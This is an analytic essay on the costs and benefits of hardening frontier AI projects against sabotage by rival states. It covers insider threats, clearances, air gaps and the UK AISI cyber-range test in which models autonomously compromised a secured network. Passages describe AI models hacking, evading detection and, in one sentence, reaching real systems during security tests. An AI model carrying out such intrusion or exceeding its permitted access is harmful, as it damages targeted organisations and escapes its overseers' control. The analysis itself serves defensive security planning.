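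The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. An agent can recommend another agent for a job, and a rival that has found a way past the screening can use it again. If agents always came in pairs and 200 people still included one agent on average, the chance of having any agents would fall from 63% to 39%, but the chance of having at least two would rise from 26% to 39%. The formula may therefore overstate the danger of a single agent and understate the danger to the two-person rule. A project could pair staff at random for the two-person rule and prevent two people from approving each other's work if one recommended the other.

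### The Manhattan Project's spies

Dean says his 0.5% rate roughly matches the share of spies among the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. According to AI Frontiers, the project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked all of them for criminal records and links to rival governments. Many of the people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, lived on site under rules that restricted contact with outsiders.

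Soviet intelligence still had several sources at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived with the British team, and the Americans relied on British assurances about him. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, were Americans. All three passed on information about the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy of it in 1949. The public learned about Hall only in the 1990s and about a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, in 2019, so there may have been others.

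Even if the project had ten spies, they would have made up less than one in 12,000 of its employees. The screening could therefore have been right about almost everyone and still failed to protect the design. This is the best historical evidence that strict vetting does not keep a determined state out of a large project.

The Los Alamos case is much weaker evidence about sabotage, because the spies there stole information and none of them is known to have damaged the work. The Soviet Union wanted a design it could copy, and it was allied with the United States until the war ended. Sabotage would also have endangered its sources, because an unexplained failure leads to an investigation. We therefore don't know how much harm a saboteur in Fuchs's position could have done before a colleague noticed.

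A rival of an AI project would face a similar choice. If it is behind, it may prefer to go on stealing useful secrets rather than risk exposing its agent through sabotage. Sabotage becomes more attractive if the leading project is about to finish, or if the rival has already copied what it needs. An insider is thus most likely to turn to sabotage late in the race, when the project has the least time to recover, so years without sabotage would not show that a project had no agents.

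There may also be fewer potential saboteurs than potential spies, because a saboteur has to change something rather than just read or remember it. A project could let several hundred researchers read its code and propose changes but allow only 20 to put changes into effect. The last row of the table would then apply to those 20. Agents among the other researchers could still propose harmful changes, which the 20 would have to recognise. Restricting who can put changes into effect would interfere less with research than keeping people from learning about one another's work, as the Manhattan Project did to protect its secrets.

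### How long a clearance takes

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the body that oversees federal vetting, says that high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, took an average of 148 days from start to finish in the first three months of 2026. That was down from 206 days a year earlier but still almost double the 75-day target. Both averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. When officials counted every case for applicants from defence companies, a Top Secret clearance took 243 days, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision afterwards, according to the trade publication ClearanceJobs. The figures also depend on agencies' records, and GAO cites a review that found several intelligence organisations recording their processing times inaccurately.

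At that pace, a company that began clearing its staff only when it decided to move to SL5 would miss the six-month deadline the SL5 Task Force has in mind. It could avoid this by clearing people early, before anyone knows whether the project will need them. The government could also process AI staff first. A thousand of their investigations would be less than 1% of the 152,000 pending in mid-2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

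About 80% of new federal workers start before their full vetting is finished, after a preliminary decision based on their forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks. A hardened project could do the same for work outside the secure areas. Letting people near its training runs on that basis would be a serious risk, because quick checks are the kind a planted candidate is most likely to pass.

### Losing researchers who come from China

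A strict American project might have to turn away many of the people it most wants to hire. Only American citizens can normally get a security clearance, and relatives or contacts in China make the background investigation harder. The Economist traced the education of almost 4,000 researchers whose work appeared at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, in December 2025. About 51% took their first degree in China, up from 29% in 2019. Among those at American institutions, roughly 35% took their first degree in China, and the same share took it in the United States. In 2022, 38% of those at American institutions had a first degree from China, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

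These percentages don't directly show how many staff would be lost. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of these researchers are now American citizens. Researchers at the conference may also not be representative of those at the secretive companies that build leading models. The Economist found that 15% of the 483 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution, though the list included marketing and design staff. But according to a leaked list of researchers at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, half were from China.

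Excluding people by origin would also be a crude way to keep out spies. Hall and Greenglass were both born in New York. And people a project rejects can take their skills elsewhere. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 still worked at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. Those ten included founders and technology executives. Sheehan and Zhuang list visa delays and suspicion of espionage among the pressures on those who stay, and harsher vetting would add to both.

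Researchers who could get a clearance may not want one. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a start-up if the alternative was living in rural North Dakota. In the 1940s a physicist who wanted to work on the bomb had few other places to do it, but a good AI researcher can choose among several companies that don't restrict travel or ask about foreign friends.

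Nevo replies that SL5 rules would bind only small groups, which is a good answer to such worries about theft of the weights. A project could staff its weight enclaves with cleared citizens and let everyone else work under milder rules. The reply is less convincing for sabotage, because people can commit it without touching the weights. The escort rule in the SL5 draft would also affect many more people than Nevo suggests, unless a later version relaxes it.

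### China's limits on travel

China is restricting its AI researchers' travel in a way that the United States is not. Government agencies have begun to require leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Companies are also asking senior researchers to hand in their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek earlier in the year (The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*). In March 2025 Beijing had only advised AI executives not to visit the United States, because of concerns about data leaks, theft of technology and the poaching of staff, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*.

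The travel limits make it harder for foreign intelligence services to approach researchers where Chinese security officers can't watch. They do nothing about agents who are already in place or whom a rival recruits inside China. They may still give a Chinese project an advantage over an American one, which could hardly confiscate its employees' passports.

A Chinese project would also depend less on people with foreign ties. About 68% of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China were still working in China in 2025, and The Economist notes that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a degree from abroad. Both facts are consistent with the lower estimate for infiltration of a Chinese project in Dean's poll.

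However, China still benefits from researchers who have worked in the United States. Johnston and Zegart (2026), in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, found 80 people with past or present American affiliations among DeepSeek's contributors. They were the most cited group in the company's talent pool, and most were living in China. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad, the share who had gone home rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. Researchers in California who would have to give up their passports on arrival in China now have a new reason to stay where they are.

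## Whether AI attackers can defeat a hardened network

RAND's security levels assume limits on the people, time and money an attacker can use. AI models that hack without human help make those limits less reliable, because a small team with a good model may now achieve what once took a large team. A rival with better AI could also find flaws that the project's own specialists and models had missed. If those flaws were enough to let the rival into an isolated network, the project's safety would depend mostly on how its AI compared with the rival's.

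### The UK test of AI hacking

The best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), AISI reported that two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. Zero Energy represents the network of an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research.

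*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The designers had left a weak route for the models to find in earlier ranges, but they left none in this one and followed many standard defensive practices.

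| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 completed | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI said GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did original security research, which it had not seen in its cyber ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A technical fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run.

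Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the conditions made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking. This hardly matters for a conflict between states, since a government planning sabotage would use a model without them. It matters more that the range had automatic security controls but no human defenders watching for intruders and responding to them.

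A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively began in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The next version of the range will test attackers starting outside the network separately from those starting inside.

The test therefore shows that good corporate security may not stop a capable model once it is inside. AISI kept internet access off, so the models succeeded without looking anything up or fetching tools from outside. The test provides no evidence that a model can cross an air gap, because these models never had to. It does suggest that a hardened project would be at risk if it relied on its outer boundary and neglected the defenses behind it, as Iran did at Natanz.

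How far the result applies to a weight enclave depends on what "hardened" means. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI thinks its results support that rating for both Astra models. However, the security company Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets".

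These findings are compatible if Irregular's hardest targets were better protected than Zero Energy. An SL5 enclave should be better protected still, but there isn't one to test. AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", and its range was meant to stay difficult for some time but was defeated the first time it was used. It would be unwise to assume that an enclave will never have to withstand more capable models than today's.

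The low cost of the attacks makes an air gap more valuable. At $168 a run, the $1 billion budget that RAND assumes for an SL5 attacker would pay for nearly six million attempts. An attacker who can reach a network remotely can keep trying until something works. Behind an air gap, each new attempt may need another contaminated delivery or another agent, and cheap computing does little to provide either.

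### The AI 2027 forecast of sabotage

In April 2025, Dean estimated how much AI hacking would slow a rival's project. His forecast supports a scenario in which China begins to unite its AI companies in 2026 and moves their researchers to an isolated zone near its largest data centre by early 2027. The United States attacks the project with increasingly capable AI. Dean thinks isolation and strict separation between teams prevent the attacks from stopping the project altogether, but he still expects it to lose 40% of its speed by December 2027.

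This forecast depends on two quantities, the hacking horizon, which measures an AI's skill, and the progress multiplier. An AI with a ten-hour hacking horizon can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take five top professionals ten hours, at no greater cost. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI research goes with AI's help than without it. Dean expresses the sabotage slowdown, the share of a project's speed lost to a rival's attacks, as a reduction in this multiplier.

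| Forecast | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American hacking horizon | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Chinese hacking horizon | 2 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
| American advantage | 2.5-fold | 2.4-fold | 4-fold | 50-fold |
| Slowdown of the Chinese project | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Slowdown of the American project | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

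In a footnote, Dean illustrates the measure with an example in which China reduces the American multiplier in August 2027 from 27.78 to 25, a loss of 10%. But his table gives 3% for that attack and 10% for the American attack on China, so he seems to have used the wrong figure. At 3%, the American multiplier would have been about 25.8 without the sabotage. The discrepancy doesn't affect the 40% figure.

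Calculated the same way, a 40% loss in December 2027 leaves the Chinese project with a multiplier of 200 instead of 333. Even 200 is 20 times its August level. If the multiplier grew at a steady exponential rate between August and December, the project would reach 200 only about two and a half weeks later than it would have without the attacks. For a project working at constant speed, a 40% loss would turn a year's work into 20 months. Two and a half weeks might still be decisive in the scenario, where AI improves enormously within months.

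The link between hacking skill and slowdown comes partly from a January 2025 poll of about ten security specialists, taken at the same session as the estimates of infiltration. Participants considered a cyberwar in which China's AI had a hacking horizon of one day, and estimated how long the horizon of America's AI would have to be for sabotage to add at least a month to America's lead within three months. Their combined answer was 23.2 days, or about a 23-fold advantage. Gaining a month in three means slowing the rival by a third, provided the attacker loses no time itself.

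Such a small group can offer only an educated guess, and Dean interprets the answer loosely, as a 10- to 50-fold advantage. The published question also doesn't mention an air gap or any level of security, although other questions in the same poll specify an SL4 data centre. The 40% for an isolated project is therefore Dean's own judgement. If the participants had ordinary company networks in mind, an attacker would need more than a 23-fold advantage to have the same effect on an isolated one.

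### How long a lead has to be

The faster hacking skill grows, the larger the advantage from a lead of a given number of months. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months gives an advantage of 2^(*L*/*d*). A 23-fold advantage is about 4.5 doublings, so it requires a lead of about 4.5*d* months.

Dean forecasts that the American horizon will double about every four and a half months in 2026. At that rate, a 23-fold advantage would require a lead of about 21 months. Between August and December 2027, he forecasts a doubling roughly every two weeks, so a lead of about two months would be enough. In his forecast, China trails by about two and a half months at the end of 2027, down from six a year earlier, yet its disadvantage in hacking grows from 2.5-fold to 50-fold. The forecast of severe sabotage therefore depends more on an explosive speed-up in AI progress than on the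 United States extending its lead in time.

AISI's results are some evidence that a few months can matter. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that AISI tested in mid-November succeeded every time. But results on a single range can exaggerate the difference between models, because a small improvement may turn consistent failure into consistent success. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

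### Which predictions for 2026 came true

Dean's expectations for the end of 2026 can be compared with events, though some concern things that the states involved would keep secret.

| Prediction for 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The best American AI solves all 40 problems in Cybench, a set of hacking-contest puzzles | Very probably true |
| The best American AI has a hacking horizon of five hours | True, and probably exceeded |
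| The Chinese frontier is about six months behind the American one | Plausible, but hard to measure |
| China starts merging its AI companies around the middle of the year | False |
| Minor data poisoning begins, and sabotage slows each side by 1–2% | Unknown |

The evidence on Cybench is indirect. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved all of its individual tasks in two categories, network attack and finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a carefully secured network with no planted weakness, in all 12 runs. For the hacking horizon, a five-hour task takes five professionals 25 working hours in total. A professional team would probably need longer than that to break into Zero Energy, though AISI has not calculated a comparable figure.

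Chinese models have also become good at hacking. TechInformed reported in 2026 that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had completed a simulated network attack. Moonshot then published the model's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. At the growth rate Dean assumed for 2026, a gap of several months between public models would give far less than a 23-fold advantage, though hidden models on either side could make the true gap larger.

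A slowdown of 1–2% would be indistinguishable from ordinary bad luck, so nobody outside the governments concerned could confirm it. On the whole, Dean was right, or too cautious, about the technology and wrong about how soon China would respond. China doesn't yet have the united, air-gapped project that the United States would be attacking in the forecast for December 2027.

### AI that repairs software before an attack

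Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. AISI staff spent two weeks using several leading models to look for mistakes in a trial version of their research platform. They fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

Software makers are now repairing far more flaws than before. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that big suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, had received fixes for more than a thousand in one month. Each repair permanently removes an opening for attackers if users install it and it introduces no new flaw.

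Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, is less hopeful about the near future. He argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expects attacks to grow while automated defences catch up (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One reason is that a defender's AI may make a bad change to a running system and cause the failure it was supposed to prevent, which attackers don't have to worry about.

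The NCSC saw a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November, but none of them exploited new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were finding familiar mistakes faster. That is a serious problem for organisations that neglect basic security, but it is weak evidence that AI attackers could defeat a project that has already corrected such mistakes and has nothing connected to the internet.

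A hardened project can also reduce the amount of software it has to defend. Suppose its AI finds each serious flaw with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance of finding every flaw is less than 1% if the software contains 100 of them, but about 60% if it contains ten. Removing unneeded features, as RAND proposes for inference sites, may therefore protect an enclave more than searching for flaws somewhat better.

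Rewriting software can remove whole classes of mistakes, for instance by using a programming language that prevents memory errors. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets its specification, can rule out more. AI makes both more practical because it can do much of the laborious work. But a proof covers only what the specification describes. It won't reveal that the specification omits something important, that someone has altered the chip, or that an authorised employee has approved harmful training data.

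Dean tentatively expects both sides to approach a "defense favoured limit" during 2028, when so few exploitable flaws would remain that better attackers would gain little. The prediction is plausible for an enclave with a small, stable set of programs that its owner can examine for months before use, but less so for the network around it, where researchers and AI models write new code every day and an attacker could still corrupt their experiments.

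A defender with weaker AI may take longer to secure its network, because its models may miss flaws that the rival's better ones can find. However, the defender has the complete code, knows how the system should behave, and can remove a component it can't make safe. These advantages may compensate for a moderate gap in AI, but there is no good estimate of how large a gap they could offset.

### Installing repairs behind an air gap

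After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC urged organisations to install security patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). An isolated project would struggle to do this, because someone has to bring each patch through the staging area, check it for tampering, test it and approve it for use in the enclave. If staff spent an hour on each of a thousand Linux kernel patches, the work would take about six people a month, full-time, and a project depends on many other programs too.

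Delay in installing a repair is dangerous because publishing the repair can reveal the flaw to attackers. On an ordinary network, they can immediately start looking for machines that still have the flaw. An air gap gives the project more time, because a rival who learns of a flaw has to get new software across the gap to exploit it, and conventional malware already inside cannot receive an update. A week's delay would therefore usually do less harm to an isolated project than to a connected one.

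Malware that could find flaws by itself would take away part of this advantage, because it wouldn't need instructions from outside and could target any unrepaired flaw inside the network. The project would then have more reason to use its own models inside the air gap to look for flaws, and to repair its own code without waiting for outside suppliers. To do this safely, it would need reviewers who could keep up with the repairs, since an automatic repair system with permission to change everything would itself be an excellent target for sabotage.

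### Attack software that acts by itself

Stuxnet's creators had to plan every step in advance, which took years. A capable AI could examine an unfamiliar network, decide what to do and recover from failures without consulting a human. That would reduce the value of keeping the network's design secret and shorten the preparation for an attack.

An AI attacker still has to get inside the network and run there. AISI could connect a large model to its simulated network, but a real attacker has to carry the model, or software the model wrote in advance, across an air gap. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte per parameter it would take up 1.4 terabytes, and it needs powerful hardware to run at a useful speed. An AI project has plenty of such hardware, but an enclave that runs only approved programs would block the model, and in the outer network a large unexplained workload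 might attract attention. Smaller models are easier to hide but usually less capable, though they are improving, so this obstacle may not last.

Evading detection is a separate skill from breaking in, and the evidence that AI models are improving at it is weaker. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of Irregular's evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy had no human defenders to evade, and AISI noted in April that its older ranges didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. A saboteur who only wants to destroy data may not care about being noticed. Covert degradation does depend on going unnoticed, because a project that detects it can return to an earlier copy of its work.

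An autonomous attacker could detect some of its effects from inside the network, for example by reading error logs. But the government that sent it could not observe it or call it off, and it might attack the wrong systems. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, according to Martin's September report. Releasing such a program would be a considerable risk for a government that wanted limited, deniable sabotage. Cutting off feedback therefore protects less than it used to against a state that only wants to do damage, but it still helps considerably against one that wants to bargain.

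### When better AI outweighs isolation

Better AI makes each attempt more likely to succeed, while isolating the network reduces the number of attempts. An attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts over the internet, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If isolation allowed only five attempts, each would need about an 18% chance to give the same result, so better AI would have to make each attempt about 180 times as likely to succeed to offset the isolation.

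Even perfect attack software may not defeat a hardened network, because it first has to get inside, and the chance of getting in limits the chance of success. For example, suppose one attempt in ten gets hostile software inside and running. Five attempts would then have at most a 41% chance of success, however good the software is. Greater hacking skill doesn't make it faster to recruit an agent or alter a shipment. But AI could improve the odds of getting in where the project regularly imports outside code, because a better attacker can look for flaws in that code before it arrives.

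The stronger side is therefore most likely to succeed against a project that changes its software every day, imports much of it, and has weak controls behind the air gap. Its lead must also come before the defender has repaired or removed most of the flaws that better AI could exploit. By the poll's estimate, the attacker would need to be at least four or five doublings ahead in hacking skill, and perhaps more against a sealed site. A six-month lead would be that large only if the hacking horizon doubled about every six weeks or faster.

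Isolation is likely to hold longer if little crosses the boundary, the enclave runs a small set of well-checked programs, and staff can stop a suspicious job and return to a trusted copy. The weaker side can adopt these measures without the best AI. But many of them limit how often researchers can change their code and what they can bring into the enclave, so a project that uses them fully may protect itself from a faster rival but slow its own research further.

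## How much hardening slows the hardened project

The last premise in the case for hardening is that the hardened project stays fast enough to matter. Some security measures, such as moving work to a secure site, delay a project once. Others, such as requiring approval for each change to the code, slow it for as long as they apply. The hardening slowdown is the share of its speed that a project loses to its own ongoing security measures. Any one-off delay is additional.

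### Building, moving and switching over

Construction delays a project only if the project has to wait for it. A developer can keep training models in its old data centre while builders work on a new one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the isolated, shielded buildings needed for the highest level of security require specialised construction and strict accreditation, which can take years. A government that started early would spend money but lose little research time, while one that decided in an emergency would have to stop work or carry on unprotected.

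Moving the staff is harder. Speaking as co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) said it would be extremely hard to get the leading engineers to move to the desert to be near a data centre. The SL5 draft avoids this by allowing secure offices in cities, but the highest level described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues may require some staff to live on site.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how much switching to tighter security slows work. After the July incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research-cluster jobs that could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a safer, more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August,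 many jobs involving its Astra models were still waiting for staff to move them to environments that met the new rules, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold.

Two weeks is about 4% of a year, but that figure is a poor estimate of how much hardening slows a project. Other research continued during the pause, while some jobs stopped for longer. OpenAI was also using the time to check how its models behaved, which a project defending only against a rival might not need to do. But a full switch to SL5 would involve much more work, such as vetting staff again, replacing chips and cutting every outside connection, none of which OpenAI had to do.

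### The daily cost of working securely

Code approval is probably the most obvious source of ongoing delay. Researchers often find a fault by changing a line, running the program and looking at the result. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside a weight enclave, so they couldn't work this way there. A problem that takes ten attempts to solve might take an afternoon on an ordinary system, but it would take two working weeks if each attempt needed a day for approval.

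At the second-highest security level described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, staff also lose wireless internet in secure buildings and AI coding assistants that run on another organization's computers. A leading AI company could replace the assistants with its own models. A state project that began without a strong model would lose more, because its researchers would have to work with worse tools until it had trained one.

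Compartmentalisation means dividing a project so that people learn only what they need for their own work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate its drawback with an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how the mix of data affects the efficiency of her company's secret training recipe.

| Security level | How Dr Chen gets an answer |
|---|---|
| No compartments | She messages a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a shared channel |
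| 2 | Her manager asks the head of the other team, who sends a summary |
| 3 | The recipe's owner authorises a summary without the secret details, and monitoring software logs the transfer |
| 4 | Two authorised people approve the summary, which then passes through a special transfer system |
| 5 | Administrators forward her request to people she may not know. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people oversee its handover on a physical device |

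Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate how long each exchange would take, but at level 5 it could easily take days, and a follow-up question would mean starting again. Dr Chen also gets only an answer to the question she asked, and can't look through the recipe and notice something that nobody had thought to tell her. Level 5 also bars staff from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this rule particularly difficult for AI research, which often depends on combining ideas from several areas.

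A project that feared only sabotage could do without most of these compartments and restrict who may make changes instead.

Requiring each enclave to fit in one building can also limit the size of a training run. A project with its chips spread evenly over three sites might have only a third of them for its largest run, though it could use the rest for experiments.

Monitoring uses computing power too. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system needs roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. If that inference made up half of a project's computing, monitoring would add about a tenth to the total. Research could slow by more or less than that, since it also depends on things other than chips.

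Investigations leave other chips idle. When OpenAI's system reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Suspected sabotage by a rival could take much longer to investigate, because covert degradation looks like an ordinary failed experiment. A project that investigated every disappointing result would lose a lot of time to accidental faults.

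A project may lose further speed if it accepts weaker domestic chips, waits for security clearances or turns away researchers who can't get one.

### What the estimates rest on

The general statements about how much hardening would slow an AI project are opinions. Thiergart said in her talk that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of American government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs", but she gave no figure. Her view carries some weight because she is campaigning for stronger security and has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much it would slow the work.

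The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed sharply about measures that would hurt productivity, mostly over whether the protection justified the lost work. Both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strict security would slow the project. However, only one of the 20 participants listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the group knew far more about attacks than about the work that the defences would slow.

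The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the standard, evidently still regards the standard's effect on productivity as something to measure. It planned to build a prototype data centre with leading AI companies in 2026. It also offered places to fellows of MATS, a research training programme, and listed "air gap implementation & benchmarking researcher productivity" among the possible topics.

OpenAI's figure for monitoring is more concrete, but it covers one measure at one company and varies substantially between kinds of work, so it cannot be converted into a slowdown for a whole project. Any single percentage for the slowdown from SL5, including those in the calculations below, is an assumption.

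### The dispute over secrecy in the Manhattan Project

The builders of the first atomic bombs argued about the same problem. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. He said in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) that this rule also made the project more efficient, because it kept people to their own tasks. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who first urged the American government to study the bomb, thought the rule slowed the work by keeping scientists from learning about one another's results.

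Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director at Los Alamos, persuaded Groves to accept a compromise in which a strong outer boundary partly replaced the inner ones. Scientists there could discuss the work fairly openly with one another, including at a regular colloquium, but lived under strict limits on contact with the outside.

In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled young technicians who operated calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the project, they solved nine in three months, nine times as fast.

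Feynman's story shows how compartmentalisation can slow a project by more than the hours people spend waiting for permission. People who don't understand the purpose of their work are less likely to find a better way of doing it. They are also less likely to notice that something is wrong with it, which would help a saboteur. The story doesn't show that secrecy makes AI research nine times slower, because it is one man's recollection of one small group, which was also gaining experience and inventing better methods at the time.

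The openness at Los Alamos let the spies Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall learn more than they could have under Groves's original rule. If a project's leaders worry more about sabotage than theft, the compromise may still be a better model than his rule.

### How long preparation takes

The SL5 Task Force's goal of switching to SL5 within six months assumes years of earlier work on buildings, chips and staff. The task force aims to finish that work by 2028 or 2029, which may be too late for its own purposes. Thiergart and colleagues were planning mainly for a laboratory close to fully automating its AI research, and they noted that OpenAI expected to have automated researchers by 2028. If both schedules held, the protection could arrive a year after the laboratory needed it.

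A large budget might not speed up hardening much. Dean reports a poll from an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. It asked participants whether they agreed that bringing an entire leading AI development effort up to SL5 would take less than six months if the government made AI security its top defence priority, with a dedicated budget of more than $100 billion. Of the 27 people who answered, 15 (56%) disagreed, six agreed and six were neutral.

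This suggests that a government can't count on money to make up for a late start, but it doesn't contradict the task force's goal, because the poll didn't specify that anyone had prepared. Dean himself forecasts that a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5, measured by protection against the theft of weights. The ten people polled in January 2025 gave a 41.5% chance that Stargate, OpenAI's giant data centre project, or a cluster of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028. Nevo expects a longer wait, writing that if American security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do it.

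Development can continue while the project is being hardened, but it is unprotected until the hardening is complete. If a project is a year from finishing and hardening takes a year, the protection comes too late to cover any of the development.

### When hardening makes a project faster

Hardening speeds a project up if it prevents more delay than it causes. Let *s*₀ be the sabotage slowdown without hardening, *s*₁ the sabotage slowdown with it, and *h* the hardening slowdown. If a project's full speed is 1, its speed without hardening is 1 − *s*₀. With hardening, it is (1 − *h*)(1 − *s*₁), assuming that attacks take the same share of whatever speed the precautions leave. The hardened project is faster only if

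*h* < (*s*₀ − *s*₁) / (1 − *s*₁).

The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Sabotage slowdown without hardening | Sabotage slowdown with hardening | Largest hardening slowdown worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 4% |
| 20% | 5% | 16% |
| 40% | 10% | 33% |
| 40% | 30% | 14% |

Against a weak attacker, almost any serious precaution slows the project more than the sabotage it prevents. A project that would lose only 5% of its speed to sabotage shouldn't accept a slowdown of more than about 4% to reduce that loss to 1%, and code approval alone could slow it that much. Against a strong attacker, even a 30% slowdown can be worthwhile, but only if the precautions work well. In the last row, hardening removes just a quarter of the sabotage slowdown, so only a much smaller slowdown from hardening is worthwhile.

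Dean's forecast that sabotage will slow the Chinese project by 40% is a value for *s*₁, not for the first column, because he assumes that the project is already isolated. If isolation itself slowed the project by 20%, it would run at 48% of its full speed. The precautions would then make the project faster overall only if sabotage would have slowed it by more than 52% without them. That is possible in his scenario, where the American attackers have vastly better AI, but he does not estimate how much sabotage would slow an unprotected project.

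The formula also treats sabotage as a steady drag. Thiergart raises the possibility that a single attack, just as AI research becomes automated, could put a project permanently behind. Project leaders who feared this might accept a larger slowdown from hardening than the formula allows, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back.

### From lost speed to a lost lead

If hardening slows a project by a fraction *h*, work that would take *T* months at full speed takes *T*/(1 − *h*) months. At a slowdown of 20%, a year's work takes 15 months. If the nearest rival keeps its pace, the three extra months halve a six-month lead, and a project with a two-month lead finishes a month behind.

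The next table adds sabotage to the same example. It again uses illustrative numbers.

| Attack | Time without hardening | Time with hardening (*h* = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 15 months |
| Mild (5%, or 1% with hardening) | 12.6 months | 15.2 months |
| Severe (40%, or 10% with hardening) | 20 months | 16.7 months |

Suppose the project cares only about finishing before its rival and fears the severe attack. If the project has a six-month lead, the rival would finish after 18 months. The hardened project finishes first whether or not the attack comes, but the unhardened one finishes first only if it doesn't. With a two-month lead, the hardened project finishes second even if nobody attacks it, so the project would do better to leave out the precautions and hope it isn't attacked. With a nine-month lead, the project finishes first whether or not it is hardened, even if the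 attack comes.

On these numbers, hardening turns defeat into victory only if the lead is between about 4.7 and eight months. If switching over also stopped all work for two months, the lower limit would rise to 6.7 months, and a lead of six months would no longer be enough. The limits depend on the assumptions, but a close race generally favours taking risks. Projects in a close race have the most reason to fear sabotage, because they could lose if they fall a few weeks behind, but they may also be the least able to spare the time for hardening.

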